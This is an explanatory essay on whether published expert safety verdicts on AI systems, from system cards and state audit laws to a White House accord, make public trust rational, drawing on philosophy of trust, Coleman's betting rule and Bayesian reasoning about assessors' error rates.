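# Does expert certification of an AI system's safety make public trust in it rational?

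## What a certified safety judgement about an AI system is

A *certified safety judgement* is a published verdict, by people presented as qualified to give it, that an AI system is or is not safe enough for a stated use. Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for danger and publish the results, and outside laboratories and government institutes sometimes do the same. Almost nobody who reads the results can repeat the tests, but people still rely on them when they adopt a system, buy it for a school, or support a politician who wants to restrict it. Philosophers have long asked when a person may believe somebody whose evidence she cannot check, and economists have studied what happens when the inspected party pays the inspector. Before using this work to decide whether such a verdict makes public trust rational, we need to know what the verdict means, which is often less than readers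 think.

Someone wondering in June 2026 whether the newest AI models could help a terrorist could have read *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just published. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But it also wrote that the model, with its safeguards off, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could make capable, well-funded attackers a good deal more capable. These findings are compatible because a model can fall short of one threshold and still be dangerous in other ways. A reader who remembers only that experts tested the model and found it safe has therefore missed most of what the experts concluded.

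### The parts of a verdict

A verdict like Anthropic's has seven parts, and changing any of them produces a different verdict.

1. The system version. Developers (the companies or laboratories that build AI systems) retrain their models, connect them to new tools and rewrite the software around them. A verdict covers the version that somebody examined.
2. The claim. "Below our threshold for novel biological weapons" is a claim about one danger. "Safe" is a claim about all of them.
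3. The conditions of use: which safeguards are on, who has access, and what the system can reach.
4. The evidence. One assessor may have attacked the model for weeks while another read the developer's summary, and the word "assessed" fits both. How far even good tests can support a claim of safety is a further problem.
5. The assessor, which is the person or body that reaches the verdict.
6. The period of validity. Attackers learn new tricks, so a verdict can go stale even if nobody touches the system.
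7. The consequence of passing or failing, which might be release, delay, restriction, legal protection, or nothing at all.

People's intuitions most often go wrong on the last part. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its own safety framework. That is about as clear a verdict of "unsafe" as a developer has published on its own product. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model. This was consistent with the verdict, which concerned what Astra could do without restrictions. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. So the verdict changed the conditions of use but did not stop the release. Somebody who had heard only the word "Critical" would have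 thought that the public version had failed its test, which isn't quite right.

The version matters almost as much, and developers have considerable say over what counts as a new one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 law also known as SB 315, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The developer sets out in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough.

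### The documents

These verdicts appear in several kinds of document. A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model, describing its test results, known weaknesses and safeguards. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability that the developer fixes in advance, along with the precautions it will take once a model reaches that level. In a *risk report*, which is broader, the developer estimates the overall risk from its models, category by category, taking the safeguards into account. A *safety case*, a format borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting.

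Of these, only the safety case has to show that the system is "safe enough". A threshold finding measures the system against a limit the developer set, and someone can accept the measurement while thinking the limit is wrong.

### Who does the assessing

Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's on Astra were both self-assessments, which is normal. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that frontier companies (those that build the most capable general-purpose models) conduct much of their own safety testing. The creator of a system is therefore often its main assessor.

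A developer may also hire a contractor, an outside firm that tests what the developer asks it to test and gives the developer the results. The contractor brings a fresh perspective and perhaps rarer skills, but it has no independent authority to report to the public.

Fully independent assessment requires more than an outside firm. Anthropic described a demanding version in a June 2026 policy proposal, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *SB 813* (2026). The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, see the unredacted risk report, and work with the developer's most capable models. It would then publish a review that had to address whether it disagreed with the developer's key claims, especially the overall risk estimate.

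Lawmakers use the word "independent" more loosely. California's SB 813, whose enacted text GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), lets an independent organisation accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Illinois rule on payment is much the same. A firm that the developer picked and paid can therefore be "independent" in law, so the word in a press release may not mean what it meant in Anthropic's proposal.

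State institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also test models before or after release. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the government seeks a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Publicly paid officials have no sales to protect, but their tests may not be public. In September, a group of advocacy organisations was still urging the president to release the framework behind these reviews, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Until he does, citizens can't find out what a federal review of a model involved.

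### Certificates and reports

A certificate in the legal sense is a document that an authorised body issues under a statute and that changes somebody's legal position, for instance by letting a product onto the market or protecting its maker in court. Under American and EU law as it stood in early October 2026, no published verdict on a frontier model was a certificate in this sense. That applies to system cards, threshold findings, outside evaluations and the reports of state institutes. They are expert reports, some very good, and the public treats them as certificates because they look like certificates and nothing more official exists.

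California nearly created a legal scheme for certifying AI models. *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' collection of the bill's successive drafts, shows that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced the scheme in March 2025 by rewriting a bill on an unrelated subject. The Attorney General would designate private bodies for three years at a time, and these bodies would certify models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. Each body would have to specify the scope and duration of its certificates and how big an update would require a new one. A developer whose model held a certificate when somebody was hurt would have an affirmative defence, so it could escape liability even if the injured person proved her case. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield" and noted an exception for intentional misconduct.

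A later draft from 2025 weakened the shield to a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that the certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person overcame that assumption with evidence. A plaintiff who alleges carelessness normally has to prove it anyway, so the presumption would probably have helped developers less than it sounds. But it would have given an assessor's verdict a fixed role in a trial.

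The bill's version of 5 January 2026, which the California Senate Rules Committee analysed in *SB 813* (2026), dropped the presumption and gave the Attorney General's role to a new state commission. The assessors, now called independent verification organisations, still faced a severe penalty, because the commission could revoke their designation if a system they had verified caused a material harm of the type they were supposed to check for.

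By June the bill had two tiers of standards, a minimum one for compliance with state law and an "advanced" one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to oversee standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity, which seems a fair point. Legislators then removed the commission and both tiers. They also changed the audit from a judgement about the AI system to a judgement about the company's procedures. In one of the last drafts, a covered audit had to assess whether a system met minimum requirements of safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

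SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives an assessor's verdict very little legal effect. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that somebody audited it to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court can weigh it along with everything else. The clause gives no special weight to a favourable result. Missing a standard doesn't by itself create liability. No company has to hire a verification organisation, and the state must post a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The state can suspend assessors for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, security lapses or conduct that casts doubt on their competence, but harm from a system they passed is no longer a separate ground for suspension.

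The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the responsible agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designation, so no designated organisation exists yet. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. It also credits the law with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations" that help keep AI safe. A newspaper reader could easily take that to mean that somebody will now check the systems she uses, which a voluntary framework doesn't guarantee.

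CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the companion law, which regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or companies in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. Their reports must cover the audit's scope, its results and the basis for them, and its limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. The account of limitations is the law's most useful requirement for judging what a verdict is worth, but the auditor owes the report to the audited company, not the public. The auditor also signs a statement that the audit followed the legal requirements. This statement covers the audit, not the AI. Auditors must include their registration numbers in advertisements. The numbers will look official, but they show only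 that the auditor has registered. Here too, the state must disclose that it does not endorse the auditors.

California set up a system of AI auditors without requiring audits, partly because its legislators had already tried to require them and failed. The Assembly committee's staff reported in July 2026 that no requirement for independent AI audits had become law in the state, although drafts of several bills had contained one, including the 2025 law on frontier models. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 had argued that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no common standards or rules of professional conduct. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If she is right, what an auditor's verdict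 means in California will change again within a few years.

Illinois went further with an Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and an audit duty that follows a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year. They must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a single incident involving a model's part in weapons-making, crime or loss of control kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also hire an outside auditor every year. The lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit", and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy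 within 30 days of receiving it.

This audit comes closer to a certificate than anything else in American law on frontier AI. But the auditor certifies only whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes it as an audit of compliance with the framework requirements. The developer chooses its own thresholds within that framework, so an auditor could truthfully certify a company that kept every promise it made, even if those promises were too weak.

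This design still has merit. An outsider can use records and interviews to check whether a company did what it promised, but there is no agreed method yet for determining whether a frontier model is safe. The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that carelessly writes "threshold not crossed" in a system card could therefore face legal consequences.

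The European Union does have a certificate in the strict sense. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, must put it through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, also found on toys and kettles, before the system can lawfully go on the market. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An accredited outside body, called a notified body, must assess some biometric systems, and AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the assessment for that product. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The CE mark will therefore often rest on self-assessment, though a false declaration has legal consequences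 that a false press release mostly lacks.

The mark is not yet in general use for AI under this Act. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The general-purpose models behind chatbots fall outside conformity assessment. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but they receive no certificate for doing so.

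The newest arrangement, and the one with the least legal force, is a one-page White House accord on what its signatories call "super intelligence". Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies undertake to monitor their models, to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have a board committee receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, but it creates no legal duties. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard noted, so the six companies could produce verdicts that cannot be compared.

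Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told his followers the next day that the accord "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology will work as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints his post together with the wording of the accord, under which the outside auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That assessment covers the controls rather than the technology as a whole. Controls can work as intended on an unsafe system, so a finding that they work is useful but doesn't show that the system is safe. The public may not even learn whether the controls work, since none of the four commitments provides for publishing the auditor's findings.

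## What it takes for trust to be rational

Zuckerberg said that the accord should make people more confident that AI will work as intended. Philosophers would call this *reliance*, which means acting on the expectation that something will work, without any view of its motives or obligations. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, since he had never agreed to keep time for them. Trust, in Baier's sense, also requires depending on another person's good will. Someone who trusts another person gives him an opportunity to harm her, is confident that he won't take it, and can fairly feel betrayed if he does.

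Baier also noticed that people can go on relying after they have stopped trusting. Customers may keep buying from a shop where somebody has poisoned the food, because they have little choice and expect the shopkeeper to protect his profits. A lot of confidence in AI is probably like this. Someone who uses a chatbot because its developer would lose a lot of money if it hurt people is relying on the developer's self-interest, and she needn't think well of the company. Such reliance can be rational. Pettit (2004) points out that people rationally rely on drivers, doctors and police officers without treating them as trustworthy.

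People trust somebody with something in particular. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, however kind her intentions. The question "Do you trust the experts?" is therefore incomplete. A mother might trust Anthropic's testers to judge whether a model could help build a weapon, but not whether the model is good for her teenage son.

### Trust and trustworthiness

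Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and they were wrong to. People make the opposite mistake when they refuse to believe a reliable witness because of her race or sex.

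The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that we have reason to trust someone when that person's own interests include looking after ours. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust is a poor goal, because it is only good to trust the trustworthy. A politician's promise that certification will "build trust" is therefore not enough to justify it, since an attractive badge on a dangerous product would also build trust.

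People can also trust a trustworthy system by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call an AI model trustworthy if it can keep to a "contract", a specific behaviour that people expect from it. A person's trust in the model is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. Suppose someone trusts a model because it has a beautiful interface. Companies with big budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so she may well be right about the model. But she would trust it just as much if somebody secretly made its predictions worse, so her trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

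Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way. Someone who avoids a safe AI system because she once saw a film about killer robots has unwarranted distrust, even if an expert shares her conclusion.

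Certification adds a step between an AI system's safety and the public's trust, because the public sees the assessor's verdict instead of the system's trustworthiness. For the public's trust to be warranted, it has to depend on the verdict, and the verdict has to depend on whether the system is safe. If an assessor passes every system, his verdicts don't depend on safety, so even people who follow them have unwarranted trust. If he fails every system, their distrust is unwarranted for the same reason. Trust is also unwarranted when the assessor is excellent but people trust any product with an official-looking logo, because their trust doesn't depend on his verdict.

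### The system, the assessor and the institution

Someone who says she trusts a certified AI system might mean the system itself, the assessor who passed it, or the institution of laws, regulators and courts that oversees both. One of these can deserve trust when another doesn't, since a careless assessor can pass a good system and a careful assessor can work under a regulator who never checks anyone. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) found that publications on the subject differ over who does the trusting, what they trust and on what basis.

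In a lecture from the early 1980s, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman retold a story that shows how trust passes through an intermediary. A Norwegian shipowner rang Hambros, a London merchant bank, late one Friday because an Amsterdam shipyard was refusing to release his ship without £200,000 in cash. Within minutes, a bank in Amsterdam had promised the yard the money. The Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, which trusted him. Coleman calls Hambros a *guarantor* because it had to cover the money if the shipowner defaulted, whereas an *adviser* stakes only the credibility of its advice.

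AI assessors are mostly advisers. If a system they passed hurts somebody, their reputation may suffer, but they haven't promised to cover the damage. The public therefore has to trust their judgement and honesty, whereas the Amsterdam bank could count on Hambros not wanting to lose £200,000. Jacovi and colleagues add that an expert who vouches for an AI model may not be vulnerable to its decisions. They treat which experts deserve trust as a question of trust between people, which facts about the model can't settle.

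An expert verdict covers a whole AI system, but a user usually relies on one answer from it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that a system can meet standards of accuracy and safety and still give users no way to inspect or contest a particular claim. A lawyer checking a citation needs to know whether that citation is real, which certification of the system can't establish.

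### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

Some philosophers think it is confused to trust an AI system. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will or commitment, and survey a long dispute over whether a machine could supply it. Ryan argues that it couldn't, because an AI system doesn't care about its users and nobody can sensibly blame it for breaking a promise. Ryan also argues that defining trust without these requirements, as a calculation that the system will probably perform, reduces trust to reliance. Bryson adds the practical worry that companies will blame the software for harms that are their own fault.

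On the other side, Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal sort of agency to AI systems. They compare these systems to the Berlin key, which nobody can take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps get people to lock up, so they count it as an agent in a weak sense. This seems like a stretch, because a key has no obligations, and the critics' complaint was that machines can't have any.

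Ferrario and colleagues make the more modest proposal that trust begins when the user stops checking. A doctor who has watched a system give good recommendations for months, and no longer monitors it, has what they call simple trust. Durán and Pozzi object that it isn't clear why mere reliance should require constant monitoring. That seems right, since hardly anyone who relies on a chair monitors it.

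Other defenders place the obligations on people. Nickel holds that a doctor who hands some of her discretion to an AI system expects it to work as it should, and that its makers have a duty to make sure it does. Sutrop holds that when we talk about trusting AI, we are really talking about trusting the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi reply that designers can't always foresee what a system that keeps learning will do, so trust in AI doesn't reduce neatly to trust in its designers.

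Certification can leave most of this dispute open. A safety verdict may give people reason to expect a system to work, which is enough for reliance, but it can't give the system obligations to them. It is easier to see how assessors and regulators could be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who thought that only things with wills are fit objects of trust but counted firms and government bodies among them. So it is natural to rely on the system and to trust, or distrust, the people who vouch for it. This also answers Bryson's worry, because a patient misdiagnosed by a certified system has a grievance against whoever told her it was safe, and they can't answer it by blaming the AI.

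### The sanction of authority

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that public trust in AI has to be trust in the institution. By this they mean the system of rules and enforcement, not the companies. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary people can't judge whether individual AI systems are trustworthy.
2. They don't judge individual aircraft or medicines either, and they trust those anyway.
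3. They trust them because an authority examines such things and punishes people who break the rules.
4. AI has no authority like that, so the public has good reason not to trust it.
5. Anyone who wants the public to trust AI should therefore build one.

The claim that people can't judge individual AI systems is hard to dispute, at least for the dangers that safety verdicts usually cover. Besides lacking expertise, people face too many systems, often don't know they are dealing with one, and frequently can't refuse. Knowles and Richards wrote, "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." This is a little dated, since many people now choose to use chatbots and can see for themselves whether a chatbot's recipes work. But someone could use a chatbot every day for a year and learn nothing about whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen.

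The comparison with aircraft is weaker. Richards made it in Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, where he said that people don't worry about food, aviation and pharmaceuticals because they trust a system that regulates them. Passengers board planes without inspecting them, but they also know that planes nearly always land safely. If airliners crashed every week, official approval would reassure few people, so passengers' calm might come from the safety record rather than the regulator.

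Medicines are a better example for the argument. A patient often can't tell whether a pill cured her or she would have recovered anyway, so she depends on other people's tests. Durán and Pozzi say a new drug has to get through clinical trials, scientific debate and an official agency before it reaches her.

Knowles and Richards argue that people trust because an authority examines and punishes, a theory they take from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. On this view, an institution wins trust when people can see that its symbols mean something (a white coat means a doctor), that it punishes members who break its norms, and that somebody has the power to enforce them. Its representatives can strengthen that trust through *facework*, which means visibly acting by the institution's rules. For AI, good facework would include announcing that a harmful system has been caught and shut down. Hiding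 failures would be bad facework, as would a jumble of companies certifying themselves.

This may well explain why people trust institutions, but it doesn't show that they should. A regulator could publicly punish a few small firms and leave the big ones alone. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, trust in a regulator is warranted only if it would weaken when the regulator stopped doing its job, and a convincing show of enforcement prevents that. Knowles and Richards see part of the problem, since they count certification as good facework only when there is a genuine audit behind it. They also think that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That seems optimistic, because looking trustworthy is often easier than being trustworthy. Still, a public record of punishments is harder to fake than a logo, and they are right to care about it.

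The claim that AI lacks such an authority was plainly true when it was made, and in October 2026 it is still mostly true of the most capable models. Aviation does have such authorities. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the entire fleet, and the American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. That regulator had itself approved the aircraft, so certification had failed, but everybody could see the failure and an authority had the power to stop the flights. Medicine has comparable powers, although they work unevenly. Alemi was found guilty of fraud only after treating patients for two decades.

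No comparable power backs the verdicts on frontier AI, because no model has a certificate that anyone could withdraw. The Illinois ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a real sanction, but it is not yet in force, so it is untested.

AI assessors have a shorter track record than airlines, which have flown millions of flights with outcomes anyone can check. Assessors have been issuing verdicts for only a few years, on models that developers soon replace, so there may be little time to find out whether a verdict was right. Knowles and Richards also point out that people whom an AI system treats unfairly often can't detect it, and so don't go to court. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. It is even weaker evidence about catastrophic dangers, because a year without incident with one model is little reason to think a more capable successor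 is safe.

The argument works best as a conditional. If an authority examined AI systems competently, punished real failures and built up a record, people could rationally trust it without understanding the systems. Very little of that exists yet for frontier models, so the public has a reason to withhold blanket trust in AI oversight, though not a reason to think that any particular system is unsafe. Punishment for harmful AI would also not be enough to make an authority's warnings credible, because officials who are punished whenever they pass an unsafe system, but never for a false alarm, have an obvious incentive to say "unsafe".

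### Coleman's rule

Even where the authority is weak, it can make sense to act on a verdict, depending on what a person stands to gain and lose. Coleman treats placing trust as a bet. Let *p* be the chance that the trusted party keeps the trust, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't, both measured against not trusting at all. A person should then place trust if

p / (1 − p) > L / G

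The rule follows from arithmetic. Someone who trusts gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average she gets *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive exactly when the odds that trust is kept are higher than the ratio of loss to gain. Coleman assumes that she is neutral about risk, and a cautious person would want better odds.

Suppose that an AI system checks whether medicines are safe to take together, and that after reading an expert verdict two people both put the odds that it will do its job at 4 to 1, which makes *p* 0.8. Either of them would lose 15 units of whatever they care about if the system made a bad mistake. One lives next door to a pharmacy, so the system only saves her a short walk, worth 3 units. Her *L/G* is 5, and since 4 is less than 5 she shouldn't trust it, because she would lose 0.6 units on average. The other lives hours from the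 nearest pharmacist, so the system is worth 5 units to him. His *L/G* is 3, and since 4 is more than 3 he should trust it, because he would gain 1 unit on average. Trust is therefore rational for him but not for her, even though they read the same verdict and have the same opinion of the system.

Whether it is rational to trust certified AI therefore varies from person to person, because people have different things at stake. An official who says everyone should use a system because experts found it safe has left out *L* and *G*, as has one who says everyone should stop because experts found it unsafe. If bad news cut the odds to 2 to 1, the man far from a pharmacy should stop using the system, but somebody who stood to lose no more than she might gain could sensibly continue without defying the experts. A verdict changes what a person should do only when it moves *p* across her own threshold,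 and how far it moves *p* depends on how well the assessor can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

This is the right rule for deciding whether to act, though Baier might complain that it is a rule for reliance rather than trust. She'd have a point, since Kant's neighbours could have used it to decide whether to set their clocks by him. Getting accurate numbers to put into the rule is harder. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing tell stories that make the costs of recruiting friends and family look like benefits, until joining seems rational. A developer's advertising can inflate people's estimates of *G* in a similar way.

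The estimate of *p* can go wrong when people copy one another's judgments. Coleman remembered that professors in Columbia University's sociology department had little contact with graduate students, so they judged them by what colleagues said. Each professor heard his own opinion repeated by someone else, took it for independent support and became surer of it. A student's reputation soared until a professor came across the student's work, and then it collapsed. Likewise, when a newspaper, a politician and a friend all tell a buyer that a model is safe, they may all be relying on the same system card.

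The rule also assumes that whoever places the bet bears the loss if it fails. A company that deploys an AI system may collect most of the gain while strangers bear much of the loss, so a bet that is rational for the company can be terrible for everybody else. A job applicant whom the system screens never placed a bet. Voters deciding whether to restrict AI have to count the losses and gains of all these people. If the possible loss is a catastrophe a million times larger than the gain, the odds of safety would have to be better than a million to one, and it's hard to imagine a test that could justify such confidence. But restriction can also mean losing benefits, and someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will give *G* a much higher value.

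Finally, rational trust can still turn out to be misplaced. At odds of 4 to 1, trust fails one time in five, but the man far from the pharmacy would have been right to take the bet even if he lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy. A person can have either without the other. Alemi had not been to medical school, but her patients had good reason to assume that a practising psychiatrist had.

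## How much a verdict should change one's confidence

Coleman's rule needs a number, the odds that an AI system will do its job, and an assessor's verdict should help people estimate it. How far the verdict should move their estimate depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the verdict is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. The calculation is one multiplication:

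odds of safety after the verdict = odds before it × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' theorem in its handiest form, and it is easy to derive. The chance that a system is safe and passes is P(safe) × P(pass | safe), where the bar means "given that it is". The chance that it is unsafe and passes is P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a system that has passed is safe:

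P(safe | pass) / P(unsafe | pass) = [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)]

### One assessor

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of AI systems of a certain kind are safe, so the odds that one is safe are 4 to 1 before testing. An assessor passes 95% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, 76 of the 80 safe ones pass, and so do 6 of the 20 unsafe ones. Each of those 6 is a *false pass*, a verdict of "safe" on an unsafe system. So 76 of the 82 systems that pass are safe, which means a pass raises the odds of safety to about 12.7 to 1 and the probability from 80% to about 93%.

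The remaining 18 systems fail. Fourteen of them are unsafe. The other four are safe, so their fails are *false alarms*. A fail therefore cuts the probability of safety from 80% to about 22%. It divides the odds of safety by 14, whereas a pass multiplies them by only about 3, because this assessor rarely fails a safe system but fairly often passes an unsafe one.

The table compares this fairly careful assessor with a lax one who passes 80% of unsafe systems and an alarmist who fails 95% of unsafe systems but also 60% of safe ones. The odds start at 4 in every row.

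| Assessor | Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Odds of safety | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Safe | 3.17 | 12.7 | 93% |
| Careful | Unsafe | 0.07 | 0.29 | 22% |
| Lax | Safe | 1.19 | 4.75 | 83% |
| Lax | Unsafe | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| Alarmist | Safe | 8 | 32 | 97% |
| Alarmist | Unsafe | 0.63 | 2.5 | 72% |

A pass from the lax assessor should barely change one's confidence. Someone who stands to lose five times what she might gain needs odds of safety above 5 to 1, so she shouldn't use the system before or after his pass, but she should use it if the careful assessor passes it. A fail from the lax assessor deserves more attention because he so rarely fails anything. The alarmist's pass is more informative than his fail. A system he fails is still probably safe, although odds of 2.5 to 1 may be too low for her to use it.

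The fact that an assessor passes 95% of safe systems is no reason to believe a pass, since an assessor who passed everything would pass 100% of them. He must also pass unsafe systems less often, and how much less often depends on the stakes. Starting from odds of 4, the woman who could lose five times her gain needs a likelihood ratio above 5/4, or 1.25. If an assessor passes 95% of safe systems and more than 76% of unsafe ones, the ratio is below 1.25 and his pass can't change her decision. If she could lose a thousand times her gain, she would need a ratio above 250, and the assessor could pass only about 4 in every 1,000 unsafe systems.

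The starting odds matter too. Someone who thinks only 20% of such systems are safe should put the probability that this one is safe at 44% after the careful assessor passes it. So two reasonable people can read the same verdict, agree about how good the assessor is, and still disagree about whether the system is safe.

### A second assessor

Suppose a second assessor, with the same error rates as the careful one, tests the system separately and also passes it. The odds that the system is safe rise by another factor of 3.17, from 12.7 to about 40. If he fails it instead, the odds drop from 12.7 to about 0.9, slightly worse than even, because a fail from this sort of assessor is much stronger evidence than a pass. If he only repeats the conclusion of the first assessor's report, the odds stay at 12.7, whatever his credentials.

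Goldman (2001) explains why in *Experts*. He asks whether a novice who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group, and he describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they always agree with him, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence to his opinion. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people makes it no more credible than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same place. Counting such agreement as extra evidence is a mistake, and Coleman's professors made it about their students.

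Goldman's argument uses the same mathematics as the single verdict. If assessors X and Y both pass a system, the likelihood ratio of the two passes together is:

[P(X passes | safe) / P(X passes | unsafe)] × [P(Y passes | X passes, safe) / P(Y passes | X passes, unsafe)]

Y's whole contribution is in the right-hand bracket. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in it are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and drops out. It also drops out if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is just as likely to go along when the system is unsafe. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An assessor who rejects a fifth of his colleague's passes at random may look independent, but his agreement adds no evidence that the system is safe.

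Y's agreement adds something only if Y had a decent chance of catching an unsafe system that X missed. Goldman thinks this can happen in two ways. Y might run his own experiment, or he might go through X's reasons, look for problems X never considered, and find that the reasons still hold. How much Y's agreement adds depends on how large that chance was. Suppose the two assessors share some of their tests, so that Y would pass 65% of the unsafe systems that X has passed, instead of 30%. His agreement then raises the odds from 12.7 to about 18.5, compared with 40 in the 30% case.

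David Coady argued in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey made a more concrete objection, which Barnett presents in *Belief Dependence* with a story about cheating in a logic exam. A student who can't solve a problem peeks at her neighbours' papers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have another, but Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's answer can count, depending on how he copied it, though most people would say it doesn't. If he looked over Beth's working first, or at least made sure that she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right.

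Lackey is right about Chad, but this doesn't seem to weaken Goldman's view much. A student who vets his sources is less likely to copy a wrong answer than a right one, so the right-hand bracket is above 1 and the formula gives him some weight. Lackey also describes two experts who separately read the same new book and both accept its claim, an example that Alves and Posselt retell in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. The pair should persuade a novice more than either expert alone, since each has judged the book with her own expertise. Two assessors who each scrutinise a developer's risk report are in much the same position. Their verdicts add some support, but neither assessor can notice what the developer left out unless she knows it from another source.

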